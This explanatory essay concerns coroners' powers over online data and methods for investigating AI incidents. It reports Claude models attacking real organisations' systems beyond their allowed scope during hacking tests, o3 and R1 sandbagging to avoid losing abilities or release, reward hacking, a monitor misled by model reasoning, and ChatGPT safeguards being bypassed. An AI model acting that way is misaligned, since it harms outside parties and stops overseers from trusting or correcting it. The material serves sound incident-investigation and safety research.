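Bereaved families campaigned for a quicker way to get this kind of evidence. The Justice Gap's *Tech companies to allow access to data for child death inquests* credits the resulting change to Baroness Kidron, a member of the House of Lords who campaigns for children's rights online. Her amendment gave a new role to Ofcom, the communications regulator. Under section 101 of the Online Safety Act 2023, Ofcom can demand information from online companies to answer a coroner's notice about a child's death.

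Coroners needed Ofcom's help. When the power came into force in April 2024, guidance on the website of the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary (2024) warned that they might not know which company to send a notice to, and might struggle to word it well without advice from someone who understood the technology. Ofcom has that expertise and can impose much larger penalties than coroners can. It can fine companies that break the Act up to £18 million or 10% of their worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

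Coroners hardly used this power at first. Ofcom had received four requests by November 2024, all from the same investigation, according to its *Section 101 powers*.

Data could also be lost before anyone asked for it, because some platforms automatically delete a user's data after a period of inactivity (Ofcom, 2025). Parliament tried to fix this with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Since 30 September 2025, Ofcom has had a duty to send a "data preservation notice" to the relevant services when a coroner provides certain details about a child's death (Ofcom, *Statement*, 2025). Coroners keep all their existing Schedule 5 powers, according to the current version of the Chief Coroner's guidance (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, *Guidance No 46 Obtaining information regarding social media use*).

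But someone still had to request preservation. In January 2026, Kidron told the Lords that coroners were not routinely doing so and that Ofcom was not routinely using its section 101 powers either (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2026).

Kidron had been speaking to Ellen Roome, whose son Julian Sweeney, known as Jools, died in April 2022, aged 14. Doughty Street Chambers' *Social media user data and inquest practice after Jools' Law* (2026) describes what went wrong in the case. The final inquest hearing lasted less than half an hour. TikTok had refused to give Jools's data to a police officer without a court order, which she couldn't get because she was not investigating a serious enough crime. The coroner's narrative conclusion noted that the family could not explain why Jools might have taken his own life. Roome has suggested that he may have been attempting an online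 challenge and did not intend to die.

Roome spent years investigating, and in July 2026 the High Court ordered a fresh inquest. The court found that the first inquiry was insufficient and that there was new evidence, some of it about Jools's use of social media. TikTok did not oppose the application and confirmed it had kept certain data.

A coroner would not have had the police officer's problem, because Schedule 5 notices don't depend on a suspected crime and were available in 2022. Doughty Street Chambers concludes that coroners should not simply rely on what the police bring them. A new investigator for AI incidents could have excellent powers and still learn very little if nobody thought to use them.

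### Jools' Law, and the chatbots it may miss

Roome's campaign also led to section 247 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026, which will require a coroner to tell Ofcom within five working days of learning of the death of a child aged 5 to 17. This will not apply if the coroner has no duty to investigate, or is satisfied that the child's use of the internet is "of no relevance" to the death. The ministers' explanation of the change, *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (2026), says that data preservation will then become automatic. Companies will have to keep the data for six months, and the coroner can ask for longer. The main provisions had not come into force by July 2026.

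Six months is short compared with how long these cases can take. Kidron said in January 2026 that the police were only just beginning to examine Jools's data, which they had downloaded in 2022. A coroner who forgot to ask for an extension could lose the evidence.

Kidron also objected to the "no relevance" exception. In a later debate reported by Parallel Parliament, she accepted that the rule should leave out children who die in road accidents or of illness in hospital, but called the wording too broad. A coroner has to judge whether the data matters before seeing any of it. That is especially hard with chatbots, because a child's parents may not know the conversations exist.

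According to Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025), the Online Safety Act covers a chatbot only if it is part of a service where users share content with each other, searches several websites or databases, or can generate pornography. ChatGPT can search the web, so at least part of it should be covered. A companion app that only talks to its user might not be, even though a lonely teenager could easily tell it more than they told anyone else.

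This may change. The law firm Wiggin reports that the Crime and Policing Act lets ministers make regulations to reduce certain harms from AI. Another law firm, Stephenson Harwood, expected the government to use its new powers to tighten the rules on chatbots (*AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws*).

None of this applies when an adult dies. If a 19-year-old dies after months of conversations with a chatbot, Ofcom has no duty to preserve the data, and the coroner can rely only on Schedule 5 and the £1,000 fine.

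*Social media giants must provide 'vast' amounts of data to Ofcom* (Hudson, 2026) reports that TikTok, X and Meta went to the High Court to challenge Ofcom's demands for data about how they moderate harmful content. They lost in October 2026, in the first legal test of Ofcom's power to make such requests under the Act. The case did not involve a coroner, but it suggests that the largest companies will sometimes contest a demand even from a regulator that can fine them heavily.

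### Inquests that looked at chatbots

At least two inquests in England have heard evidence about ChatGPT, and in both it came from the dead person's phone.

Luca Walker, a teenager, died in May 2025, and the coroner's court in Winchester recorded his death as suicide. Particle.news' *Inquest Says Teen Bypassed ChatGPT Safeguards Before Suicide* reports that police forensic work showed he had been using ChatGPT shortly before he died. A detective sergeant described the exchange to the court and said that the chatbot had a safeguard prompting users to seek help, but that users could get around it. Luca's parents told the court that they did not know he was struggling.

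The other inquest ended with an open conclusion. Charlotte Leader, 23, had been dead for about a year when she was found in her flat in Bolton. Particle.news' *Coroner Leaves Cause Unresolved in Bolton Woman's Death* reports that the pathologist could not determine the cause of death. Her phone's last activity was on 30 July 2024, when she sent ChatGPT messages asking for help. Police found no evidence of drugs or of a clear intention to die, and said she had no other contacts.

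The conclusion was open because of the state of the body, and better access to ChatGPT would not have changed what the pathologist could see. The messages still helped, since they gave the last date she was known to be alive. They might also have given some indication of how she was feeling or whether she was ill.

Both inquests were in the black-box position and had only some of the messages. Neither appears to have heard evidence from OpenAI, or to have examined which version of the model replied, what instructions it was running under or whether the company's systems had flagged the conversation. In Luca Walker's case, a coroner considering a prevention of future deaths report would have had good reason to ask a company witness how often that safeguard failed and whether OpenAI already knew.

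A coroner can examine these questions. Doughty Street Chambers cites Dove, a 2023 Court of Appeal case, which established that a coroner investigating a suicide can look at what worsened the person's mental health and then consider whether it helped cause the death. That could clearly include months of conversations with a chatbot.

### Tumbler Ridge

A Canadian case shows how little evidence the authorities may get if a company refuses to cooperate. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people and wounded several others in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in an attack that included a mass shooting at the secondary school. Ali reports in *B.C. reviewing legal options against OpenAI in Tumbler Ridge tragedy* that an investigation linked the shooter to threats made on ChatGPT.

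British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said in September that OpenAI had refused to share the Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history with the government. She was announcing a lawsuit that the province had filed against the company in California (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*).

Two days after that report, the American magazine *Mother Jones* published an account of the alleged conversations. According to The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026), the magazine alleged that ChatGPT had discussed violence with the shooter in vivid terms and had given advice on getting around its own safeguards. The article did not describe its sources. If the account is accurate, the public learned from a leak what the government had asked for and failed to get. Correcting any errors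 or omissions in the account would require the full record, which OpenAI has.

A coroner in British Columbia can summon witnesses and documents, so an inquest into the shooting would have a better claim to the records than a minister who asked for them. But a summons from a Canadian province has no direct force in California, so the coroner would need OpenAI to cooperate or an American court to help. Even the complete chat history would show only what the shooter and ChatGPT wrote to each other. To find out what OpenAI's staff knew about the threats and what they decided to do, the inquest would need the company's internal records and witnesses.

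### Could a coroner demand the model itself?

No coroner in England and Wales appears to have asked a company for a model's weights, but the wording of Schedule 5 is probably wide enough to allow it. Weights are files, so they should count either as documents or as "any other thing", and a coroner can require things for testing.

A coroner may be unable to obtain the weights, however. A medical practice that rents a model doesn't have them, and the developer's British subsidiary may not have them either. In KBR (2021), the Supreme Court decided that the Serious Fraud Office could not use its own power to demand documents held abroad by an American company with no office or business in the UK. The big American AI companies do business in the UK, so a court might treat them differently. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and would find it harder to object on these grounds.

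The developer could also argue that the weights are irrelevant. A coroner can demand only what relates to the investigation, and the main question is usually by what means someone died. In the prescription case, the answer is an overdose of warfarin, and the developer would say the coroner can establish that without knowing what happened inside the model. The duty to make a prevention of future deaths report arises from what the investigation reveals and gives the coroner no separate power to investigate. An Article 2 inquest would give the coroner more scope to demand evidence, because "how" then includes the circumstances of the death.

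Requiring an AI company to hand over a model's weights may be unreasonable, because they are among its most valuable secrets and a coroner's office is not a secure place to keep them. The coroner can vary a notice after an objection, and a sensible compromise might be to have an independent expert test the model on the developer's own computers.

By the end of an inquest into a child's death, the developer might have deleted the model the child used. Nearly five years passed between Molly Russell's death and the end of her inquest, and AI companies replace their models far more often than that. Data preservation notices cover information about a child's use of a service, which would include the child's conversations but might not include the model that produced the replies. A developer that deleted an old model on schedule, without thinking about any particular death, would probably not commit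 an offence.

Doughty Street Chambers argues that it is hard to justify not asking for social media data, because coroners can't know in advance how much it will help them. The argument is weaker for an AI model's weights, because a coroner can read a conversation unaided but would need specialists to learn anything from the weights. Even the specialists might be unable to say why the model gave a particular answer.

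## Can the cause of a model's action be established with full access?

The people with the best chance of explaining a model's actions are specialists at the company that made it. They have the weights, the training records and the transcripts, which record each run's inputs, written reasoning, actions and results. They can also rerun the model as often as they like. In 2026 Anthropic investigated four incidents in which its Claude models had got into real organisations' computer systems. It learned a good deal, but withdrew its first explanation and found no definitive cause in training.

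### Four incidents and an explanation that didn't last

All four incidents happened during tests of hacking ability. In each test, a Claude model had to attack a fictional target and find a piece of secret information. The prompt said there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the internet open. Anthropic reported that:

- Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package in a public repository and got into a security company's database.
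- An internal research model broke into an unrelated organisation's system, then stopped when it recognised a real company's name.
- Claude Opus 4.7, in four separate runs, attacked a real company that had nearly the same name as the fictional one.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 got into an outsider's system after its own target became unreachable and its attempts to abandon the task failed.

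Anthropic disclosed the first three incidents on 30 July, after scanning about 141,000 transcripts. The scan had missed some, and the fourth came to light in August. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

In its July report, Anthropic treated the incidents as closer to operational failures. It said Claude had apparently attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation. The evidence was that Claude regularly wrote this in its chain of thought. By 10 September, Anthropic had published a fuller assessment and withdrawn that explanation, conceding that it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

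Anthropic now thinks the models were partly at fault because they interpreted evidence in whatever way justified carrying on (biased reasoning) and persisted with tasks even when this could hurt someone (recklessness). The detailed work covers the first three incidents, and METR, an independent evaluator, has agreed to investigate all four.

An investigator bound by a coroner's rules on finality might have been unable to revise the July explanation. The mistake in this case was naming a cause too early, although people who worry about open conclusions usually fear that investigators will give up too soon.

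### What the model wrote and how it answered questions

Anthropic's main method was to read the chain of thought alongside the actions. Mythos 5 generally described everything it encountered as part of a simulation. To see whether the evidence supported this, researchers showed each tool output from the run, on its own, to a separate copy of Mythos 5. The copies labelled 79% of the outputs as probably coming from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly recognised such evidence as real in only three cases, or about 1%. It had attributed 72% to the simulation and ignored the question in the other 27%.

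Part of that gap comes from how the comparison was set up. The copies had to answer the question, while the model in the run could ignore it. The model had also read a prompt saying there was no internet access, which the copies hadn't. Such context can be good evidence, just as a visitor to a film set can reasonably take a police car for a prop. But Mythos 5 kept to its view as contrary evidence piled up and never tested it systematically, which looks more like bias.

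The chain of thought can be incomplete, as Anthropic warns, and can also mislead the reader. The company tested one of its monitoring systems, which uses another Claude model to look for dangerous behaviour, on the Mythos 5 transcript. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions when it could read the reasoning, and about 50% when researchers removed the reasoning. A human investigator might be easier or harder to persuade, but it would be sensible to have someone read the actions before the reasoning.

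In the second method, researchers cut the transcript off at some point, added a question from a human and sampled the model's answer. Soon after Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, about 88% of its answers acknowledged that its actions might affect the real world, but almost none did by the time it published. Anthropic takes the early figure to suggest that the model knowingly did something that might be harmful.

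The model's answers were not very stable, though. It often responded differently to "What's going on?" than to "Are you connected to the real internet?" It acknowledged possible harm 13% of the time normally and 27% of the time when the question came as a private note that operators would not read. When it admitted some chance of harm and researchers asked why it was continuing, it retracted the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back in 7%.

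Hypothetical questions can be even less reliable. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) compared the choices models made in written dilemmas with their behaviour in coding tasks. Kimi K3 never chose a shortcut in 200 dilemmas, but cheated in 83 of 120 coding episodes. Gemini 3.6 Flash chose a shortcut twice, but cheated in all 120 episodes.

A coroner can question a witness who remembers the event, but a model asked follow-up questions generates new text from an old transcript, so questioning it is closer to running an experiment than to taking testimony.

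### Changing the transcript and running it again

In resampling, researchers run the model again from a chosen point in the transcript, usually with one detail changed, and count how often it still takes the action. This method does not rely on the model's self-reports.

At two points before Mythos 5 had done anything harmful, researchers added signs that the systems were either real or simulated. When they added signs at the later point that the systems were real, the model wrote that the target might be real in about 88% of runs, up from about 11%, but the share of runs in which it acted outside the test stayed at about 45%. The changes at the earlier point also had no significant effect on what it did.

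Bluntly telling the model that the host was on the public internet worked better. It then never tried to publish the package by its original route, but in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to publish it.

Mythos 5 didn't stop more often once it began to write that the internet might be real. It should have if it had acted simply because it thought the internet was fake, so the July explanation can't be complete. But the blunt statement did make a difference, so the model's view of whether the internet was real probably mattered somewhat.

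The timing of reminders also mattered. The model stopped in 90% of reruns when a reminder to touch only the systems named in the task came immediately before its next action, and in 40% when three of its own turns came in between. Anthropic suspects a "momentum effect", in which the model carries on partly because it has already been carrying on.

The results for Opus 4.7 were easier to interpret. In its reasoning, the model plainly described the target as a real website, and it seemed to assume that the exercise allowed it to attack. It acted against the company in about 69% of reruns of the original situation. Adding a business record showing that the company was real barely changed the rate (67%). A notice on the company's system forbidding access cut the rate to 23%, and in nearly all of those reruns the model only read information and changed nothing. A forceful note from the operator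 cut the rate to zero, but this is weaker evidence of the original cause, because a model may obey a plain ban whatever it had assumed before.

Resampling can also show how unusual an event was. The internal research model stopped its attack when it recognised a real company, but when researchers reran it from that point for up to ten actions, it stopped only 5.5% of the time. If it had the same chance of stopping in every further ten actions, independent of what came before, it would have about a 43% chance of stopping within a hundred actions. If its decisions were closely linked, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which assumption is closer to the truth.

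The method has limits. The added text is artificial, and in longer reruns another Claude model has to invent the outside systems' replies. The earlier transcript also stays in place, so the model may be continuing misbehaviour that had already begun.

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes 720 short tests in which researchers interrupted an agent's reasoning with a sentence that backed its first-choice move, a sentence that backed its second choice, or a neutral one. The more confident the agent already was, the less the sentence backing its second choice swayed it, so an edit to a model's reasoning that has no effect may have come too late. Even the neutral sentence changed the preferred move 9.6% of the time, so an edit with a small effect may have done no more than any interruption would.

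One way to deal with the timing problem is to test every point, as *The Point of No Return* (2026) does for deception. For each sentence in a model's response, researchers keep everything up to that sentence, sample many continuations and estimate the probability that the outcome is deceptive. A jump from 10% to 80% at one sentence would show where the deception became likely, but not why the model wrote that sentence.

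### Looking inside the model

Anthropic's fourth method was to examine the model's activations. One tool, a natural language autoencoder, turns the activations at a point in the text into a paragraph describing them. Another, the template lens, scores how closely the activations resemble those that usually come before a particular word.

At 234 actions, Mythos 5's reasoning explicitly described its environment as simulated. At 44 of these (19%), the autoencoder's description indicated that the environment was real. The template lens also found slightly more signs of words such as "perhaps" than in a comparison sample. These results are consistent with the model having doubts it did not write down, but Anthropic calls the evidence weak. Autoencoder descriptions can contain fabrications, and the lens scores only single words.

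Some descriptions are also ambiguous. After a few of Mythos 5's answers, the autoencoder produced phrases such as "building a justification for continuing". That phrase might reveal a hidden motive, or it might just describe the text, since the model was then writing an argument that its situation was simulated.

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason for caution. It describes an automated system that finds odd behaviour in models' responses, edits the prompt and measures how often the behaviour still occurs. For example, Google's Gemma 3 misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. The names of the function's inputs, "max" and "min", had apparently caused the mistake, since it appeared in only one of 30 answers when the system changed them to "a" and "b".

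Karvonen and colleagues then asked an AI predictor whether particular edits would change a model's behaviour. They gave some predictors one of three tools that read activations, including a natural language autoencoder. None of the tools improved on predictions made from the transcript alone. The autoencoder's descriptions almost always mentioned both the detail in the prompt and the behaviour, but explicitly linked them as cause and effect for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

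These experiments used smaller models than Mythos 5, and the tools might do better on other questions. Still, examining a model's internals reveals less about cause than an autopsy does. Anthropic got its clearest evidence of cause by rerunning the exact model in nearly the same situation, which requires access to the model but not an understanding of its internals. The company says it trusts the chain of thought and follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. That trust is a little surprising after what happened in July.

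### The search through training

Anthropic also looked for the origin of the biased reasoning in its training records. It found mild versions in about 2% to 3% of Mythos 5's episodes of reinforcement learning, the stage at which a model learns from rewards. One common form was reasoning that a shortcut was acceptable because the tests wouldn't check for it. But these rates did not rise during training. They probably would have risen if training had consistently rewarded the behaviour.

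In a rarer pattern that looked more like the incident, Mythos 5 did something reckless, dishonest or destructive and excused it on the grounds that the setting was simulated. This happened in about 0.025% of episodes, many of which came from faulty tasks with no proper solution. The model was right that these settings were simulated, so it may have learned to assume the same elsewhere.

The best lead came from Anthropic's decision about which version of Mythos 5 to release. It had trained one version with some early exercises in respecting limits, such as accepting that a task was impossible, and another without them. Employees found the version without them much more usable, and the company chose it. Researchers later took a copy of the model saved midway through training and gave it a wider set of these exercises. Its average score for biased reasoning, on a scale from 1 to 10, fell from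 about 5.2 to 2.8, while the finished Mythos 5 scored about 4.1. Anthropic now thinks that leaving the exercises out was a mistake and probably contributed to Mythos 5's unusually bad behaviour.

Even so, the company reports finding no "definitive root cause". A coroner does not need one, and the missing exercises might well pass the coroner's test as a cause of Mythos 5's general tendency. It is harder to say that they probably contributed to this incident. In a simulated version of the hacking test, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, but seven other Claude models also did so in 12% to 39% of their runs.

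### Which of the five questions did Anthropic answer?

1. **What happened?** The transcripts answered this almost completely. Anthropic still missed one incident at first and later corrected two details, including how many systems the research model had got into.
2. **Which component failed?** Several did. The test environment exposed the internet, the prompts did not specify which systems were in scope, and the models behaved badly. For the early Opus 4.6, the command for abandoning the task also failed.
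3. **Why did the model act as it did?** For Opus 4.7 there is a fairly good answer: it assumed that it had permission. For Mythos 5, Anthropic found several things that changed its behaviour and several that didn't, but could not establish what it believed. "Biased reasoning" names the pattern without fully explaining it.
4. **What in training produced that tendency?** This stayed open, with one probable contributor.
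5. **Did the action cause the harm?** Largely yes, since the intrusions were themselves harmful. Mythos 5's package reached 15 outside machines, but Anthropic believes they all belonged to security firms that were deliberately installing new packages in isolation to inspect them.

An overall finding of "undetermined" would be misleading here, as in the prescription case, because Anthropic knew enough to fix the environment, write better prompts and change its training.

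### A general method for asking why

Anthropic was dealing with its own emergency, whereas Singh, Kroiz, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2026), in *Model Incrimination*, try to develop a method that would work for other cases. They now call this kind of work model forensics.

Their essay *If we had a misalignment warning shot, would we be able to tell?* explains why the answer matters. Suppose an agent deletes the code that monitors it. A simple block on destructive commands may be enough if the agent was confused, but an agent that was deliberately avoiding oversight may get around the block. The researchers call a harmful action a mistake if the model didn't realise it was causing harm, and misalignment if the model knew it was violating the user's intentions and went ahead.

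Under the protocol, investigators first read the chain of thought to come up with possible explanations. They then change the environment to test what each explanation predicts, and use other methods where needed. Nobody can look up the true motive, so the researchers treat agreement between independent experiments as their standard of evidence.

They practised in six test environments where AI agents do something worrying. In one, Kimi K2 Thinking had to make a small change to a software library, but the library's many existing errors blocked the change. The model could fix them all or break its instructions and work around them. It worked around them in 13% of runs, and its reasoning often mentioned how much work it would take to fix the errors.

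The researchers concluded that the model was taking shortcuts to save effort. It used fewer workarounds when there were fewer errors, as it should if it was avoiding effort. When asked about the situation from outside, it never advised leaving the errors alone, which it should sometimes have done if it had misunderstood the task.

The investigators couldn't settle whether the model knew the user would object. They let it choose how broadly a reviewer would check its work, expecting that a model that had knowingly misbehaved would prefer a narrow check. It showed no such preference, but it might have suspected a test, misunderstood the choice, or been willing to cut corners but not to hide it. The essay therefore reports no substantial evidence of misalignment and adds that this conclusion could easily be wrong. This is close to a coroner's narrative conclusion, because it makes one finding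 and expressly leaves another open.

The paper also concludes that reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by cheating, is strategic in the most advanced models but not in weaker ones.

### Was o3 confused?

An earlier set of case studies from the same project led to a public disagreement. In one of the studies, models took a maths test and found a document warning that if a model scored above 50%, developers would remove its mathematical knowledge instead of releasing it. Some models then deliberately did badly, which researchers call sandbagging.

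*Why Did My Model Do That?* originally attributed sandbagging by DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's o3 almost entirely to confusion about what the user wanted. The researchers had made two separate sets of edits to clarify that nobody was asking for a low score. Sandbagging largely disappeared in R1 after these edits, which also worked on o3.

Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, objected to the conclusion about o3. In an earlier and larger study that Schoen had worked on, o3 sandbagged when a high score threatened its release or its abilities, but not when the score had other consequences. Schoen argued that a confused model should have been confused in those cases too.

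The researchers replied that the original prompt mentioned release, so only a warning about release would conflict with it and cause confusion. Schoen then produced results from prompts that did not mention release. With many of these prompts, o3 still sandbagged to a statistically significant degree when its release or abilities were at stake, but it never did so for the other consequences. The researchers accepted that this answered their objection. They had already said they regretted the wording of their conclusion.

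Schoen and the researchers still disagreed about the original edits. Schoen thought they proved nothing, since some combination of changes can probably make almost any bad behaviour disappear. The researchers answered that they had designed the edits to remove only confusion, and had tried them on o3 without searching for a version that worked.

An edit can fail to have its intended effect. When the researchers added a sentence telling R1 plainly that they wanted to measure its maximum ability, it still sandbagged in 35% of runs, compared with 6% after the more thorough edits. In many transcripts, R1 acknowledged the new sentence and then found reasons to disregard it.

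Some of the disagreement was about what counts as an explanation. Schoen claimed only that a wish to be released or to keep its abilities explained part of o3's behaviour, and the researchers thought this plausible. The coroner's test allows for partial causes, so using it would have separated the issues early on, but it would not have shown how much weight the edits deserved.

Researchers can be too suspicious of a model's behaviour or too ready to excuse it. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that vague concepts and weak causal tests lead people to read too much into models' behaviour. The essay on warning shots lists ten worrying cases that have more innocent explanations. Schoen, by contrast, worries that "the model was confused" has become too easy a defence. *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, The Cognitive Revolution's notes on an interview with Schoen, describes how hard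 it is to convince sceptics that a particular transcript shows anything worse than confusion.

### Unknown for now, or no single answer?

Some of these causes may become known later. Anthropic's account improved considerably in about six weeks, and it could test an idea about training because it had kept a copy of the model from midway through training. Experiments are also getting cheap. Karvonen and colleagues say one of their automated investigations costs $1 to $2, although investigating a real incident involving thousands of actions would cost far more. An investigator who expects this progress to continue should keep the model and leave the finding open to revision.

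But waiting could also make causes harder to establish, because better tools might not make up for the loss of visible reasoning. Schoen notes that visible reasoning is shrinking as models learn to do more without writing it down. OpenAI similarly worries that "metagaming", its term for a model's reasoning about oversight or feedback outside the task's scenario, may not stay visible in the chain of thought.

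The other possibility is that some questions about why a model acted have no single answer, however good the tools become. The simplest reason is that several causes can operate at once. Aditya Singh and Gerson Kroiz studied a case in which Kimi K2.5 was asked to improve an email to investors. In 65% of runs, it added a warning that the company's technology was helping to persecute an ethnic minority. Removing the ethical concerns cut this to 35%, and removing several other factors as well cut it to about 3%.

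The causes also interacted. Moving the company from Myanmar to Sweden made a difference of 6 percentage points in the original version, but 16 points once other reasons for the warning were removed. Ethics had the largest effect, but the model's own explanations mentioned it less often than protecting investors and complying with the law.

A coroner can handle several causes at once, but questions about belief are harder. The essay on warning shots, drawing on ideas from Jack Lindsey, suggests that a model may be "split-brained", meaning that one part of its processing might produce an action while another represents disapproval of it. If that happened in Mythos 5, the question of whether it believed the internet was real might not have a yes-or-no answer. Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief.

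Some causes are probably just undiscovered, and some questions about belief are probably badly posed. An investigator can avoid part of the problem by asking what would have changed the action. For Opus 4.7, the question "would a clear notice forbidding access have made an attack much less likely?" has a good answer, which is useful to whoever has to prevent the next incident. That answer does not settle whether the model should be trusted elsewhere, which is one reason people will keep asking about its beliefs.

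These experiments also work best on regular behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues excluded unstable cases from their main evaluation, such as a story whose heroine changed from Sarah to Anna after trivial edits to the prompt. They think such effects may eventually be explainable, but don't expect anyone to be able to predict them now.

Models usually choose their words partly at random, which also makes causes harder to establish. *The Point of No Return* collected pairs of responses, one honest and one deceptive, that the same model had produced from an identical starting point. In the invented prescription case, the developer ran the model 200 times without seeing the wrong dose. If the true error rate were one in 1,000, the model would still have an 82% chance of giving 200 correct answers in a row. The wrong dose that day might then have been due to chance. An investigator could still ask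 why the model made that error once in 1,000 times instead of never, but might need many thousands of runs to begin to answer.

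## What changes when the investigator cannot open the model?

Anthropic had full access to its own models and still found no definitive root cause for the Claude incidents. Most people who investigate an AI incident have much less access. A hospital has its own logs, and a coroner may have a few messages from a dead person's phone. Poor access makes some questions much harder to answer than others. Whether anyone kept the right version of the model also often matters more than whether the investigator can look inside it.

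### What each level of access allows

Dehghantanha and Homayoun divide an investigation into four phases and ask what an investigator can do in each with white-box, grey-box or black-box access. The table summarizes their answers.

| Phase | White-box | Grey-box | Black-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | Weights, training data and settings, as well as logs | Logs, prompts, stored documents, records of tool use | Inputs, outputs, timing and visible behaviour |
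| Preservation | Signed copies of weights and data, with a history of both | Dated snapshots of documents, logs and settings that keep changing | Transcripts, times and the version name the provider gives |
| Analysis | Tracing behaviour to training data, comparing weights with an earlier version, reading activations | Matching logs with each other, rebuilding the route of an attack, rerunning the parts within reach | Probing from outside, or studying a substitute model |
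| Reporting | A strong causal account that others can check | A probable account with gaps | An account of behaviour, with low confidence about its cause |

Dehghantanha and Homayoun warn that the white-box methods provide indicators rather than automatic proof, because in large models the results are often approximate and hard for others to reproduce. A grey-box investigator can often show how a hostile instruction reached the model, but not why the model followed it. A black-box investigator may have to build a second model that imitates the first and study that instead. Nobody yet has a good way to tell how far conclusions about the imitation apply to the original.

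The whole scheme comes from a position paper by Dehghantanha and Homayoun, who call their workflow "a first scaffold, not a validated standard". Nobody has tested the scheme on a range of real investigations.

### What disappears first

Some of this evidence lasts for years and some for less than a second. Investigators who seize a computer traditionally copy its working memory before its disk, because the memory is lost first. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose a similar "order of volatility" for AI systems, starting with the evidence that disappears soonest:

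1. The memory of the chips running the model, including its activations
2. The full text in front of the model when it acted, including hidden instructions and retrieved documents
3. Messages on their way to and from tools
4. The working memory of the computer running the agent's software
5. Logs of requests and responses
6. The store of documents that the system consults
7. Saved records of the agent's actions, and its own memory files
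8. The weights, and copies of the model saved during training
9. The training data and the history of how the developer used it

The first four are usually lost before anyone knows there has been an incident, unless someone had already set up the system to record them. Logs exist only if someone turned logging on, which is one reason the EU AI Act requires it for high-risk systems.

The longest-lasting evidence, such as the weights and training data, is often the best guide to the cause, but it usually belongs to the developer. The people who first notice the harm are more likely to have the short-lived evidence, if they have any. A client who loses money to a rogue AI financial assistant may have a few screenshots, while the evidence that could explain the loss is on a server owned by a company the client has never heard of.

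Losing the activations may matter less than their place at the top of the list suggests. If the exact text and the weights both survive, a developer can run the text through the model again and compute very nearly the same activations. Goyal, Cen and Ho did this with thousands of stored transcripts from four language models in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026). The text the model processed is therefore probably the most urgent thing to save.

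### Why running the model again may not work

Rerunning its models gave Anthropic its clearest evidence of cause. An outsider who tries the same thing can fail for several reasons.

The simplest reason a rerun may differ from the original run is chance, so a single rerun proves little. Agents vary even more. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a forensic study of an agent called OpenClaw, found that the agent could respond to the same reminder request by creating a scheduled task or by editing one of its own files. The text that the software assembled for the model differed slightly between runs, and outside services sometimes sent different replies. Settings files and folder layouts were the same each time, so they are firmer evidence than the agent's reasoning or its choice of tools.

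The stored documents may also have changed. Staff who discover a corrupted entry in a database will want to delete it. If they do so before taking a copy, any rerun will use the corrected database, and investigators may wrongly conclude that the database was never the problem.

Providers also often change a model, its hidden instructions or its safety filters while keeping the same public name. OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, then reversed it within four days, all under the same name. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) points out that researchers who had tested GPT-4o a few days earlier could not know whether their results still applied. The paper also gives a more serious example from December 2025, when reports emerged that xAI's Grok could generate sexualised images of minors. It remains unclear which version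 produced the images and which one xAI later released to fix the problem.

A developer may also withdraw a model or refuse to let investigators use it. Goyal and colleagues note that outside researchers could not query the main model involved in a 2026 investigation at OpenAI.

In the invented prescription case, if the developer had updated the model between the mistake and its 200 test runs, the correct answers might show only that the new version works.

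"Replay" can also mean reconstructing an old run from stored responses. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a system for recording what agents do, distinguishes this from running a live model again. The reconstruction comes out the same every time, so it is good evidence of what happened. But it can't show what the model would have done with a different prompt, because no model is running. An investigator who wants to know why the model acted as it did still needs access to the model.

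### Proving which model it was

Dehghantanha and Homayoun want model version attestation, a verifiable, dated link between an observed behaviour and the exact model, settings, retrieved documents and serving conditions that produced it. It serves a similar purpose to the label on a blood sample, which keeps a pathologist from testing the wrong person's blood. Without it, an outsider has to assume that the model they are testing is the one that caused the harm.

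The model names that companies provide don't reliably identify the configuration that handled a request. Between March and May 2026, Ristea and Mavroudis repeatedly sent the same prompt, with the same settings, to six OpenAI model names. Each reply came with a "system fingerprint", a code that is supposed to identify the configuration used. Across 69,600 replies, every name returned more than one fingerprint. The steadiest, a dated version of GPT-4o, had 37, and the undated name GPT-4.1 had 223.

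OpenAI did not necessarily change the model 223 times. The fingerprint can also change with the hardware and software around the model, so the weights may have stayed the same for the whole two months. An outsider can't tell whether they did. OpenAI now describes the field as deprecated and has left it out of its newer interface, so outsiders may soon lose even this unreliable clue.

Ristea and Mavroudis suggest two better methods. In the first, the provider runs the model inside a protected area of the hardware, which records the weights and settings and signs every output with a key tied to that record. Anyone with the signed output can later check which configuration produced it, without seeing the weights. This method requires the provider's cooperation and expensive new infrastructure, and it doesn't protect against cheating by a provider that controls the whole signing process.

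In the second, outsiders regularly send the model test questions and watch for changes in its answers. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) shows that a simple statistical test can detect a single step of extra training if the service reveals the probabilities the model assigned to each possible next word. But only 23% of the services the researchers could reach through one large marketplace returned these probabilities, and hardly anyone outside the companies monitors models this way. A provider that recognised the test questions could also tune a new model to answer them as the old one did.

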